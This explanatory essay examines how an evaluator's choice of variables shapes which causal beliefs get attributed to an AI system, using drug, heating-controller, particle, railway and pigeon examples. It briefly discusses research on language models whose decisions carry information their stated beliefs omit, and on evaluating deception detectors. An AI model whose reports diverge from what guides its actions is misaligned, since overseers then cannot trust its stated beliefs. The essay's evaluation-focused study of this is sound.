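# Whose variables? Ontology choice when eliciting an AI system's causal beliefs

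## What does it mean to say that an AI system has a causal belief?

A causal belief is a belief about what would happen to one thing if something else changed. A doctor who expects a drug to lower a patient's blood pressure has one, and so does a driver who expects the car to stop sooner if she brakes harder. People who test AI systems want to know which causal beliefs, if any, guide a system. A hospital may want to know why a program recommends a treatment. Developers carrying out an alignment assessment (an evaluation of whether an AI system's goals, beliefs and conduct are what its developers and users intend) want to know what the system expected its actions to bring about. Elicitation is any procedure meant to identify such beliefs from a system's answers, decisions or internal states.

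Suppose an evaluator asks whether a medical AI believes that a certain drug lowers blood pressure. The evaluator has already picked out two features of the situation, whether a patient takes the drug and how high the patient's blood pressure is, and is asking how the AI connects them. The evaluator could instead have asked about the dose, or about average pressure over a day rather than one reading at the clinic. And if the AI's recommendations depend on some other feature of the patient, neither "yes" nor "no" will describe the AI well. An ontology is a set of such features and the values each can take, and the evaluator needs one before asking the first question.

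### Variables, graphs and interventions

A variable is a feature of a situation that can take different values. Philosophers disagree about what causes and effects are. The older candidates are events and facts, but people who work with causal models often take causes and effects to be values of variables, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Metaphysics of Causation* notes.

Three variables are enough to show how such a model works. Let D be 1 if a patient takes the drug and 0 if not, let B be the patient's blood pressure, and let S be 1 if the underlying condition is severe and 0 if it is mild. In a causal graph, each variable is a point, and an arrow runs from each direct cause to its effect. Here one arrow runs from S to B, because sicker patients have higher blood pressure, and another runs from S to D, because doctors mostly prescribe the drug to sicker patients.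 The evaluator is asking about the arrow from D to B.

A structural causal model adds an equation for each variable, which gives its value in terms of its direct causes and an error term for everything the model leaves out. With invented numbers, the equation for blood pressure might be

B = 140 + 30S − 10D + U

where U is the error term and averages zero. Say that half the patients are severe cases, and that doctors prescribe the drug to 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones. Then patients on the drug have an average pressure of 154, and patients off it have an average of 146. Anyone who only read the records would see the drug go together with *higher* pressure, although the equation has it lowering pressure by 10 points in every patient.

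To find the 10-point effect, one has to set D instead of observing it. An intervention is a change that sets a variable's value from outside and affects other things only through that variable. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes do(D = 1) for an intervention that gives everyone the drug. This intervention replaces the model's equation for D with D = 1, leaves the other equations unchanged, and removes the arrow from S to D in the graph. Average pressure is 145 under do(D = 1) and 155 under do(D = 0), and the difference is the causal effect.

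Real experiments can fall short of this ideal, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Causation and Manipulability* gives conditions that rule out such failures. The experimenter's choice must be the only thing that decides who takes the drug. The choice must not affect blood pressure by any route other than the drug, as it would if swallowing any pill calmed the patient. It also must not have a cause that affects blood pressure in some other way, so the experimenter cannot base the choice on S. The other causes of blood pressure must stay as they were.

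An AI system can predict very well without having the causal belief an evaluator might read into its predictions. The same encyclopedia entry gives two sets of equations that imply the same correlations but different effects of an intervention. In the drug example, a system that had seen only D and B could reproduce the 8-point gap in the records with a model in which the drug *raises* blood pressure. Its forecasts for untreated and treated patients would be accurate until the prescribing policy changed. So a causal belief here means what a system expects would happen to one variable if an intervention set another.

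### The world's causes and the system's model of them

The causal model that describes how drugs and blood pressure actually work is easy to confuse with the one that guides the AI. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, write M* for the true causal model of the environment and Mᴬ for the agent's subjective model of it. An answer is truthful if it matches M*, and honest if it reports the value that Mᴬ makes most probable, given what the agent has observed. If the drug does nothing, but the AI's model has it lowering blood pressure by 10 points, the answer "it lowers blood pressure" is honest but false.

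Their running example is an AI that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. The wind gauge jams and now always shows "no wind", which is an intervention on the measurement, and the AI learns of this. An AI that had only learned to repeat the gauge would keep answering "no wind", but a capable one whose answers are checked against another station will ignore the gauge and infer the wind from what else it knows. The change in its answers is evidence that its model has wind causing the reading and not the reverse.

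Friedl and colleagues consider only questions about the values of variables and leave questions about causal structure for later work. A natural extension to causal questions is that the AI believes the drug lowers blood pressure if, in Mᴬ, expected pressure is lower under do(D = 1) than under do(D = 0). But this definition relies on a strong assumption in their framework, that M* and Mᴬ contain the same variables and every question names one of them. They acknowledge that this sets aside ontology mismatch, a difference between the variables the evaluator uses and those that guide the system. Without the assumption, Mᴬ may contain no D to intervene on.

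### Belief as a summary of behaviour

Philosophers give two main kinds of account of what would make it true that an AI has one subjective model and not another. The evidence an evaluator needs depends on which kind they adopt.

On one account, having a belief means behaving as one would predict from that belief. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) calls the method of prediction the intentional stance. You treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, and predict that it will act accordingly. On this account, anything whose behaviour this strategy reliably predicts across many situations is a believer in the full sense, and no further fact determines whether it has beliefs.

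One objection is that this account attributes beliefs to too many things. Dennett himself gives the example of a lectern, whose staying put we could predict by saying that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. He replies that this description doesn't help us predict anything new, because we already knew the lectern would not move. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) mentions that some versions of the view might attribute beliefs to thermometers, and that some philosophers therefore add background conditions. It still concludes that every viable theory of this family predicts that language agents (agents built on language models) have beliefs and desires.

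Attributing a belief to an AI system is useful to an evaluator only if it predicts something new, which attributing beliefs to a lectern does not. Suppose an evaluator has seen a medical AI prescribe a drug to patients with high blood pressure. Saying that the AI believes the drug lowers blood pressure adds nothing if it only redescribes those prescriptions. The attribution has to predict something else, for instance that the AI will withhold the drug from a patient whose blood pressure is already too low. For a causal belief, the new cases should include interventions, because observed correlations alone cannot distinguish between rival causal models.

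Recent work suggests that capable language models pass a demanding test of this kind. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave models 500 cases in each of three areas. For each case, they asked for three probability reports and 13 decisions, such as whether to test a patient for chronic kidney disease or take a bet. They tried to explain all 16 outputs with one number per case, which they read as the model's degree of belief. For the most capable models, a number inferred from the reports ranked the decisions well, and a number inferred from the decisions ranked the reports well. Ranking scores ran from about 0.8 to 0.95, where 0.5 is chance. Weaker models did much worse, and often changed their decisions when the researchers described the same payoffs differently.

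Kidney disease is a fact about a patient, so a belief about it isn't causal. But one of the other areas comes close to the drug question, because the models had to predict which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average outcome. Such a prediction is a belief about what an intervention does. The result is good evidence that "belief" can be a useful word for such behaviour. It is weaker evidence about *which* variable the belief concerns, because all 16 prompts in an area asked about the same yes-or-no event, which the researchers had chosen.

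Behaviour also depends on more than belief. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) splits an agent's decision into a belief about the current state, preferences over outcomes, and a mechanism that turns both into an action. An AI that withholds the drug may doubt that it works, or may weigh side effects heavily. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested stated beliefs without assuming what the model's preferences are. They asked models for the probability of a diagnosis, asked for a decision in a separate conversation, and checked whether the decision carried information about the true diagnosis that the stated probability lacked. It did, so the stated beliefs were incomplete, though only slightly for the strongest models.

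### Belief as an internal state

The other account puts the belief inside the system, as a state that represents something about the world and helps to produce the system's behaviour. Psychologists tend to talk about people this way. *The Emergence of Causal Curiosity from Prior Causal Belief Networks* (2026), for example, defines causal beliefs as mental representations of how events, agents and variables are linked through cause and effect. Some sceptics hold that a language model cannot have such states because it only predicts the next word. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) answers that this confuses a system's goal with its means of achieving it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans track the truth at least some of the time. Whether a given model uses representations or relies on memorisation and a kind of table look-up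 is a question about its algorithm, and *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) argues that much of the dispute over AI belief and understanding depends on the answer.

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for calling an internal state belief-like, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy.** On matters where the model ought to know the answer, what the evaluator decodes from the state should mostly be true.
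- **Coherence.** The decoded beliefs should fit together logically and survive rephrasing.
- **Uniformity.** The same method of decoding should work across subjects, for cities as well as for numbers.
- **Use.** The model should draw on the state, in the way one draws on a belief, when it produces its output.

The usual tool for finding beliefs in a language model is a probe, a small separate model that takes in the language model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text) and outputs a label such as "true" or "false". A probe's accuracy alone is a poor guide to whether it has found a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein tested an earlier probe that scored above 80% on common facts, but its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when they added sentences containing "not", so it wasn't tracking truth.

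The most important standard for causal beliefs is use, and testing it requires intervening on the model itself. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine pushing a model's internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false". If the model then advises a person going out in the rain to take a newspaper, it was using that state as a belief. Their example is hypothetical, but similar experiments have been run. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) gave models prompts that contradicted what they knew, for example by claiming that New York is the capital of France. They measured how strongly "Paris" and "New York" were each represented in the model's internal states as it reasoned. Amplifying one of the two steered the final answer in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases. These beliefs are about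 plain facts. For a causal belief, altering the state should also change what the model expects under do(D = 1), without changing what it expects from patients who happen to be on the drug for other reasons.

Herrmann and Levinstein turned to internal states partly because they thought language models' behaviour was too limited to reveal stable beliefs. That argument has weakened since 2024, as Smolin and Wilder's results show. The two accounts also overlap. Dennett holds that a system rich enough to be predictable in many situations must have a correspondingly rich internal organisation, and the use standard ties any internal belief to behaviour. An evaluator can sensibly gather both kinds of evidence without settling the metaphysics. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) similarly treats an AI's beliefs as a causal model that tracks its behaviour, whatever its architecture.

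On either account, the evaluator also has to say *what* has the belief. Smolin and Wilder had a model reason about a case several times and then asked for a probability. About half of the variation in its answers to a given case depended on the reasoning that preceded them. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, also found prompts that seemed to change what a model believed, so a statement that looked like a lie might have been honest in its context. "The AI believes that the drug lowers blood pressure" may therefore be true in only some conversations.

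### Where the evaluator's variables come in

An evaluator can investigate a system's causal beliefs in three ways. They can ask it questions and study the answers, change its circumstances and observe what it decides, or look for the beliefs among its internal states and alter those states to see the effects.

The wording of a question sets its variables. In "Does the drug lower blood pressure?", the drug is either taken or not, and blood pressure either falls or doesn't. An AI will usually answer in those terms, but one that answers "yes" may have been working with doses, or with nothing that closely matches the question. People have the same problem. Dennett imagines a customer who asks for some baked beans and gets the reply "How many?" He thinks that language constantly pushes us into this sort of precision, and that we then mistake the precise sentence for the belief we had all along.

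When an evaluator infers an AI's causal beliefs from its decisions, the variables are the things the evaluator changes. Someone who edits the "current medication" line in a patient's file, and sees the AI's recommendation change, has learned that the recommendation depends on that line. Concluding that the AI has a belief about the drug takes a further inference. Dennett's thermostat illustrates the difficulty. We say it believes the room is too cold, but the same mechanism, connected to other parts, could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so nothing in the device itself makes its state about temperature. A system's state becomes hard to interpret as being about anything else only as the system gains more ways of sensing and acting. A medical AI has many more of these than a thermostat, but a test that changes a single line of a file uses very few of them.

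The evaluator then has to put the result into words, and usually several statements would be true. In *Belief Attribution as Mental Explanation*, Ying, Hillel and colleagues (2025) showed 41 people a game character searching boxes for keys and asked them to rank plausible statements of what it believed. The rankings correlated much more strongly with a statement's causal relevance to the character's actions (0.81) than with its probability (0.36). People report the belief that explains what they saw, so the belief they report depends on the scene they were shown.

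When researchers look for a belief in a model's internal states, they choose the variables as part of their hypothesis. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues could measure "Paris" against "New York" because they had named both candidates in advance, and their measure counts how often the chosen word appears when the model puts its own internal states into text. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) reports a state that researchers can decode and that affects the model's predictions, in a setting where a known process with known hidden states produced the text. In medicine, researchers have no such known process to check against. Yamin and colleagues point out that many probes learn from labels researchers provide, which brings in outside information and makes it harder to read the output as the model's own belief. A probe trained on the labels "takes the drug" and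 "does not take the drug" will put every patient in one of those two groups, even if the model itself distinguishes patients by how closely a doctor is watching them.

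## Can two evaluators attribute different causal beliefs to one system and both be right?

Take a heating controller whose model of a building has three variables: the outdoor temperature O, the indoor temperature I, and the heater gain H, which is the number of degrees the heater adds at its current setting. The model has one equation:

I = O + H

For now the heater stays at one setting, so H is fixed at 15. When it is 5 degrees outside, the controller expects 20 degrees indoors. Under do(O = −5), it expects 10.

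Two evaluators, Ana and Ben, want to know what the controller believes about the weather. Ana describes the building with O and I. The expected value of I falls from 20 to 10 when an intervention lowers O from 5 to −5, so she draws an arrow from O to I. Ben describes the building with O and G, where G = I − O is the gap between the indoor and outdoor temperatures. The gap is 20 − 5 = 15 before the intervention and 10 − (−5) = 15 after it, so he draws no arrow from O to G.

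The two graphs lead to the same predictions, even though they seem to disagree. When it is −5 outside, Ana uses I = O + 15 to predict that the room will be 10. Ben adds his constant gap of 15 to −5 and also gets 10. They will agree at every other outdoor temperature too.

The missing arrow in Ben's graph means that the weather doesn't affect the *gap* between indoor and outdoor temperature, not that it has no effect indoors. The gap stays constant only because the indoor temperature follows the outdoor temperature degree for degree. Suppose instead that a controller for a deep cellar has a model in which the room stays at 20 degrees whatever the weather. In that model the weather has no effect indoors, but Ben would draw an arrow because the gap grows from 15 to 25 degrees when the outdoor temperature drops.

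| Controller's model | Expected I as O falls from 5 to −5 | Ana's graph (O, I) | Ben's graph (O, G) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I = O + 15 | falls from 20 to 10 | arrow | no arrow |
| I = 20 | stays at 20 | no arrow | arrow |

Ben's choice is also reasonable, and a heating engineer might well prefer G. A building loses heat at a rate roughly proportional to the gap, so a heater running at constant power keeps the gap steady while the indoor temperature drifts with the weather.

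Both evaluators can be right, as long as each names the variables. "The controller believes that O affects I" and "the controller believes that O does not affect G" are both true. A contradiction appears only when someone shortens them to "it thinks the weather matters" and "it thinks the weather doesn't matter".

### Translating a whole causal model

*Phenomenological Causality* (2022) describes the possible states of the world as points in a space and variables as coordinates that we lay over it. The building on a 5-degree day is a single point, with coordinates (5, 20) for Ana and (5, 15) for Ben.

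The philosopher Peter Spirtes, in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, worked out what a change of coordinates does to the rest of a causal model. His example is a pair of particles on a line, at positions P₁ and P₂. Each stays where it is unless something moves it, and neither affects the other. He then redescribes the pair with two new variables:

C = 2P₁ + P₂

D = P₁ + 2P₂

The new description loses no information, because anyone who knows C and D can calculate the positions as P₁ = (2C − D)/3 and P₂ = (2D − C)/3.

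Whether an action counts as an intervention on a single variable depends on which other variables are in the set. If the particles are at 2 and 3, then C = 7 and D = 8. Moving the particle at 2 to 0, and leaving the other alone, changes one variable in the original description but two in the new one, since C falls to 3 and D to 6. Conversely, lowering C to 4 while D stays at 8 changes both positions, moving the particles to 0 and 4.

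Correlations change as well. Suppose we have many such pairs, and the two positions are statistically independent, each with variance 1. Then C and D each have variance 5 and their covariance is 4, so their correlation is 0.8. Researchers normally take a strong correlation to mean that one variable causes the other or that something else causes both. Here, neither C nor D causes the other, and Spirtes argues that the positions are not hidden common causes, since C and D are only the positions redescribed.

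The translation is more complicated when the original model has an arrow. Let A cause B, with B = 3A plus an error term, and define C = 2A + B and D = A + 2B. In the new model, C and D each depend on the other, so the single arrow from A to B becomes a loop.

Eberhardt (2016), in *Green and grue causal variables*, extended Spirtes' result to linear structural equation models in general. The algebra behind such translations is short. Write a linear model as x = Kx + e, where x lists the variables, the matrix K holds the strengths of the arrows, and e lists the error terms. Now pick any invertible matrix T and define new variables y = Tx. They obey

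y = (TKT⁻¹)y + Te

which is another linear model, usually with different arrows. Eberhardt calls the resulting indistinguishability "quite general", though he says he doesn't know whether it holds for models whose error terms take new values at every time step.

### Grue, and the search for the right variables

Eberhardt's title refers to a puzzle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman set out in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Something is "grue" if we examine it before a fixed future date and it is green, or if we don't examine it before then and it is blue. Every emerald we have examined so far is both green and grue. The puzzle is why we expect the emeralds we find after that date to be green and not blue.

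The date in the definition of "grue" doesn't show that the word is more artificial than "green", because someone who grew up with "grue" and its partner "bleen" (green and blue swapped) would need a date to define "green". Spirtes' particles have the same symmetry, since P₁ is as much a mixture of C and D as C is of the two positions. Goodman argued that we trust "green" because we have long used it in successful predictions.

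Unlike Ana and Ben, who don't disagree about anything, people who expect green emeralds and people who expect grue ones disagree about what they will find. An evaluator can still run into Goodman's problem by extrapolating from a limited set of tests. For example, an evaluator might test the heating controller only at outdoor temperatures up to 15 degrees, using a variable that equals the gap I − O at those outdoor temperatures and the indoor temperature I at higher ones. The variable has been 15 in every test. If the evaluator expects it to stay at 15, they will predict that the controller expects a 15-degree room on a 20-degree day. Ben, extrapolating from the same tests, will predict 35, and at most one of them can be right.

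For the particles, there is a natural argument that we can identify the right variables by considering how we could intervene on them. Each position belongs to its own region of space, so a person can move one particle by acting in one place. To change C and leave D alone, they would have to move both particles at once by coordinated amounts. Spirtes grants the intuition but doubts that it helps in the sciences where variable choice is hard. In the theory of interventions, what follows from a change doesn't depend on whether anyone could produce it reliably. Inflation and GDP also don't occupy separate places as the particles do. A language model's beliefs are likely to be more like inflation than like a particle, at least when the evaluator asks about patients or economies.

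Simplicity looks like a more promising way to choose variables, but the simplest graph need not answer the evaluator's question. Spirtes found that the "wrong" variables tend to produce graphs with more arrows, correlated errors and loops. When he wrote, no known method could provably infer graphs with both correlated errors and loops, so researchers have good reason to avoid them. In the heating example, the simplest graph uses Ben's variables for the ordinary controller and Ana's for the cellar controller. An evaluator who always took the graph with the fewest arrows would switch variables between controllers, draw two identical graphs, and miss that the controllers expect opposite things of the weather.

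### What survives translation

Predictions don't depend on the choice of variables if they concern a fully specified change, meaning one that fixes every value the model needs to produce an answer. "The outdoor temperature falls to −5 and the heater stays at its setting" is fully specified, so Ana and Ben must give the same answer to it. "The outdoor temperature falls to −5 and everything else stays the same" is underspecified. If the indoor temperature stays the same, the room remains at 20 and something must supply the extra heat. If the gap between indoor and outdoor temperatures stays the same, the room cools to 10.

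Several things that people read off a causal graph can disappear or change:

- Whether there is an arrow at all, as with Ana and Ben.
- Whether a cause is direct. Suppose the outdoor temperature affects the temperature of the walls, W, which affects the room. With O, W and I as the variables, O affects I only through W. Replace W with the difference W − O, and O becomes a direct cause of I, because holding that difference fixed no longer blocks the effect.
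- Whether two variables are independent, as with the particle positions and their mixtures.
- Whether the graph is sparse, meaning that it has few arrows for its number of variables.

Comparing two attributions therefore requires a translation rule. *Equivalent Causal Models* (2020) proposes that two models are equivalent when they agree on all the essential causal information that their common variables can express. This test is sensible when the models share many variables, but Ana's and Ben's models share only O, so it would barely test them. Showing that they agree requires the translation rule G = I − O.

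### When adding a variable changes the answer

So far the heater has stayed at one setting. If the controller instead adjusts it to keep the room at 20 degrees, then H = 20 − O. When the outdoor temperature falls from 5 to −5, the heater gain rises from 15 to 25 and the room stays at 20. Ana, who looks only at O and I, finds no effect and removes her arrow. An evaluator who includes H and holds it at 15 finds that the room cools by 10 degrees.

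It would be odd to deny that the controller believes cold weather cools the room, since it uses its model to turn up the heat and prevent that. The philosopher James Woodward, who defines causation in terms of interventions, has held that one variable is a cause of another as long as *some* set of variables reveals the effect. By that rule, the outdoor temperature is a cause of the indoor temperature even if Ana can't detect the effect. One objection is that a person could then hold a true causal belief about O and I without knowing how to use it, because they had never heard of H. An evaluator can avoid this dispute by reporting what they held fixed, such as "with the heater at a constant setting, the controller expects a 10-degree drop".

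Variable choice has an even stronger influence on questions about what caused a particular event, which philosophers call actual causation. In a standard example, an engineer flips a railway switch, and an approaching train takes the right-hand track instead of the left-hand one. The tracks rejoin further on, and the train arrives at its destination. Did flipping the switch cause the train to arrive?

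Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, first model the tracks with one variable, whose values are "left" and "right". The train arrives either way, so flipping the switch is not a cause of the arrival. Then they use two variables, one for whether the train goes down the left-hand track and one for whether it goes down the right-hand track. Their definition lets us hold some variables fixed while we ask what would have happened without the flip. If we hold fixed that the train did not go down the left-hand track, then without the flip it would not have gone down either track. It would not have arrived, so the flip is a cause in the second model.

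Halpern and Pearl ask whether a change of representation can turn a non-cause into a cause, and answer, "It can and it should!" They reason that the two models describe slightly different situations. Using two variables for the tracks represents them as separate mechanisms, either of which might fail while the other works. *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (2014) makes the general point that adding a variable to a model commits the modeler to the possibility of intervening on it. If we rule out the case where the switch is set to the left but no train is on the left-hand track, the switch is again not a cause.

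Whether the flip counts as a cause also depends on the definition of a cause. In another version of the story, the two variables record whether each track is blocked, and both tracks are clear. Halpern and Pearl's definition still counts the flip as a cause, because the flip would have made a difference if the left-hand track had been blocked. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) revises the definition to hold variables fixed only at their actual values, so the flip no longer counts as a cause.

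If a rail-control AI tells an evaluator that the flip caused the arrival, it might have misunderstood the junction, or it might take track failures seriously. The evaluator would learn more by asking what would happen with the left-hand track out of service.

None of this makes causal claims arbitrary. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, write that "Nature does not provide a uniquely correct set of variables", but that once a modeller has chosen the variables, the world determines which equations are correct. They conclude that judgements of actual causation are partly subjective, although the effects of interventions are not. They also suggest checking whether a verdict settles as the modeller adds variables, which is a reason to accept it, or keeps flipping, which is a reason to distrust it. Likewise, once an evaluator has chosen the variables for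 a system's model, the system's expectations determine which arrows belong between them.

### The older debate about interpretation

W. V. Quine described a similar problem in *Word and Object* (1960). He imagines a linguist working on a language that nobody has translated. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". But "undetached rabbit part" or "brief stage of a rabbit" would fit the occasion as well, and either would keep fitting everything the speaker does if the linguist adjusted the rest of the translation enough. Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is correct.

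Donald Davidson's principle of charity requires an interpreter to assume that a speaker is mostly right and mostly consistent, because otherwise the interpreter couldn't work out the speaker's meanings and beliefs together. The principle gives us a reason not to say that the ordinary heating controller thinks the weather is irrelevant indoors, since that would make the controller wrong about the room and inconsistent with its own predictions. But it gives no reason to prefer Ana's attribution to Ben's, since both credit the controller with the same accurate expectations. It also needs care in an alignment assessment, where the evaluator may be looking for the errors that charity tends to explain away.

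The remaining indeterminacy is a little riskier here than Davidson thought when he called it harmless, like the choice between Fahrenheit and Celsius. Changing the scale of one thermometer doesn't change any arrows in the causal graph, but replacing the indoor temperature with the gap mixes two variables, and someone who doesn't notice the change will misread the graph.

In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), David Lewis argued that some properties are objectively more natural than others, and that when several interpretations fit a person's behaviour, we should prefer the one that credits them with thoughts about the more natural properties. This counts against interpretations that use grue, or the variable that switches from gap to indoor temperature at 15 degrees. It gives much less reason to choose between indoor temperature and the gap, since both are ordinary physical quantities.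 Lewis's proposal is also riskier for AI systems than for people, because it is an empirical question whether trained systems settle on the variables we find natural.

How much indeterminacy remains depends on what a belief is. If attributing a belief only summarises behaviour, as Dennett holds, then Ana and Ben are equally right and there is nothing more to find out. If a belief is an internal state, one of them may have the better description. A program that stores the number 15 and adds it to each outdoor reading is closer to Ben's account, while one that looks up indoor temperatures in a table is closer to Ana's. An evaluator can sometimes inspect the program to check, whereas Quine's linguist had only behaviour to go on.

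### Do the evaluator's goals settle the matter?

Woodward accepts that the choice of variables depends on goals, but denies that this makes causal claims a matter of taste. He means broad goals, such as causal explanation or prediction, not a researcher's fondness for certain variables. Once the goal is clear enough, the system under study determines which variables serve it well. He defends several criteria for causal explanation, including proportionality, which requires describing a cause in exactly as much detail as the effect depends on.

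The heating example supports part of this. Whether the controller expects the pipes to freeze on a cold night depends on the indoor temperature it expects, and Ana's graph shows directly that this temperature depends on the weather. Ben's graph is more convenient for finding out what the controller thinks the heater contributes. For each goal, there is an objective answer about which graph requires less further calculation.

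However, both of those goals fall under "causal explanation", so the broad goal alone did not determine the variables, and we also had to specify what we wanted to explain. Woodward allows for this, since he accepts that researchers may study different features of a system without threatening the objectivity of their results. Two evaluators can therefore share a broad goal, meet every standard that goes with it, and still draw different graphs.

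*A Model-Based Approach to the Problem of Variable Choice* (Rice, 2025) argues for justifying variables by the limits of the available measurements, data and modelling techniques, which it calls the "tyranny of availability". The phrase fits much AI evaluation, where the variables are often whatever a log file records. Availability can justify using the outdoor reading and the room thermometer, but it can't make them the variables that guide the controller.

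Woodward's criteria are for describing the world's causes well, but an evaluator wants to describe a system's *model* of those causes, which may be a poor one. For example, a controller might confuse the outdoor temperature with the time of day and expect the room to cool every evening, even when the evening is warm. Outdoor temperature would still be an excellent variable for explaining how the building behaves, but the evaluator would need the time of day to describe what the controller expects.

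## How finely should a cause be described?

Ana and Ben drew different graphs because they picked different quantities. Evaluators who agree on the quantity can still divide it up differently. One might sort patients into those who take a drug and those who don't, while another records the dose in milligrams. These variables differ in grain, which is how finely a variable divides up the possibilities.

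In the standard philosophical example, from Stephen Yablo (1992), a pigeon named Sophie has been trained to peck at targets of any shade of red, and at nothing else. She sees a scarlet target and pecks. Did she peck because the target was scarlet, or because it was red? Yablo prefers "red", since she would have pecked at a crimson target too. He therefore introduced proportionality, the requirement that a cause be described in just enough detail, which Woodward later adopted.

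Yablo's exact condition, as Woodward (2018) reports it in *Explanatory autonomy*, has two parts. A property C of the target is proportional to an effect E if:

- for any more general property that includes C, E would not have happened if the target had had the general property without C;
- for any more specific version of C, E would still have happened if the target had had C without that specific version.

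Sophie would have pecked at a red target that wasn't scarlet, but she would not have pecked at a coloured target that wasn't red. "Red" therefore passes both parts. "Scarlet" fails the first part because the target didn't need to be scarlet for her to peck, and "coloured" fails the second because being coloured wasn't enough.

It is less clear what is wrong with a cause that is not proportional to its effect. The survey *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* separates three views, on which proportionality affects whether a causal claim is true, how well it explains, or whether it is sensible to say in conversation. The first view is hard to accept. Shapiro and Sober (2012) imagine that Y depends on X, and that X = 3 and X = 22 both produce Y = 6. If X is in fact 3, then "X = 3 caused Y = 6" gives more detail than necessary, but calling it false would be absurd. Likewise, hemlock killed Socrates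 even though other poisons would have killed him too.

### Falsity and omission

Woodward treats proportionality as a matter of degree. At a minimum, he requires that some intervention on the cause would change the effect. The scarlet claim meets this requirement, because painting the target blue would stop Sophie pecking. Claims that meet it can still differ in how well they describe what the effect depends on. A claim can imply a dependence that doesn't exist, as "Sophie pecks at coloured targets" does, since she doesn't peck at blue ones. It can also leave out a dependence that does exist, as the scarlet claim leaves out crimson. Of several claims about the same effect, we should prefer the one that captures more of what the effect depends on and adds nothing untrue.

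On this version, a description can be very fine and still lose nothing. Hitchcock, in *Proportionality and Causal Dependence*, imagines a picture hook that holds up to 20 pounds. He hangs a 32-pound picture on it and the picture falls. Yablo's condition favours saying that the picture fell because it weighed more than 20 pounds. But we could also explain the fall in two steps, with W for the weight in pounds and F for whether the picture falls:

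W = 32

F = g(W), where g(W) is 1 if W is greater than 20, and 0 otherwise

The first line states what happened, and the second states how falling depends on weight. Together they are accurate and complete, so Woodward's version gives no reason to prefer the coarser variable "more than 20 pounds".

Hitchcock prefers W, the weight in pounds, because it also helps to predict the cost of shipping the picture and whether a stronger hook would hold it. "More than 20 pounds" suits only this one hook. The philosopher Vera Hoffmann-Kolss made a similar point in 2014, that how finely a cause should be described can depend on the effect. Woodward accepts this in his reply to Hitchcock. If you can't lift more than 50 pounds, knowing only that the picture weighs more than 20 won't tell you whether you can carry it. Woodward suggests applying proportionality to whole groups of variables instead of one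 cause and one effect at a time.

### Does the condition favour "red" at all?

Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, argues that proportionality either fails to favour the red explanation or favours something much worse. She targets an earlier version of Woodward's condition, which required every change in the cause to go with a change in the effect. Sophie pecks at scarlet but not at cyan, so a variable with only those two values meets the condition as well as "red or not red" does, and the condition doesn't favour either variable.

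Requiring a variable's values to cover all the possibilities rules out scarlet-or-cyan, because a target can be olive green, but it also makes overly broad causes count as better. Suppose that Sophie also pecks when someone feeds her, tickles her chin or stimulates her cerebellum. A variable that takes one value if *any* of these happens or the target is red, and another value otherwise, covers more possibilities than "red or not red", so it is the better cause by this standard. Franklin-Hall points out that ecologists explain a shortage of rabbits by a boom in foxes. Under this standard they should instead cite "foxes, or a flood, or hunters, or influenza, or an earthquake". Readers would learn almost nothing from that explanation about what happened to the rabbits, a problem she calls "explanatory hypoxia".

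McDonald, in *The Proportionality of Common Sense Causal Claims*, replies that "all the possibilities" has to mean all those relevant in the situation. Near a factory that makes paint chips only in scarlet and cyan, the two-valued variable covers every relevant possibility, so scarlet is a proportional cause, but it isn't one among chips of every colour. I think this is right about scarlet and cyan, but someone still has to decide which possibilities are relevant. When the subject is an AI system, the evaluator largely makes that decision by choosing the test cases.

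Woodward answers both halves of the objection with his revised condition. The scarlet-or-cyan claim does badly because it leaves out crimson and olive green. The long list combines the colour of the target and the tickling, which are separate variables because an experimenter can change one without changing the other. Blindfolding the pigeon stops it from responding to red targets but not to tickling, and we can't represent that difference if we merge the two. The merged variable therefore leaves something out too, and a graph with a separate arrow from each cause does better.

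### When further detail makes no difference

The revised condition still doesn't make "red" better than a list of every shade together with a rule saying which ones Sophie pecks at. Woodward accepts this. He argues only that we are *allowed* to use the coarser variable, and his justification is what he calls conditional irrelevance. A fine variable is conditionally irrelevant to an effect, given a coarse one, when three things hold:

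1. Interventions on the coarse variable can change the effect.
2. Interventions on the fine variable can change the effect.
3. Once an intervention has fixed the coarse variable, no further change in the fine one that is compatible with that value changes the effect.

The exact shade of a target matters to Sophie, because changing it from scarlet to navy stops her pecking. But it matters only because it determines whether the target is red. She pecks at every shade of red and at no other colour.

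Scientists rely on the same relation when they predict the behaviour of a gas from its temperature, pressure and volume without tracking the molecules. Almost all arrangements of the molecules that agree on those quantities lead to the same large-scale behaviour. Woodward says "almost" because there are rare exceptions, and he allows approximate versions of the condition. The condition is still demanding because all or nearly all differences between such arrangements must be irrelevant to the effect. Finding a few different arrangements that give the same temperature isn't enough.

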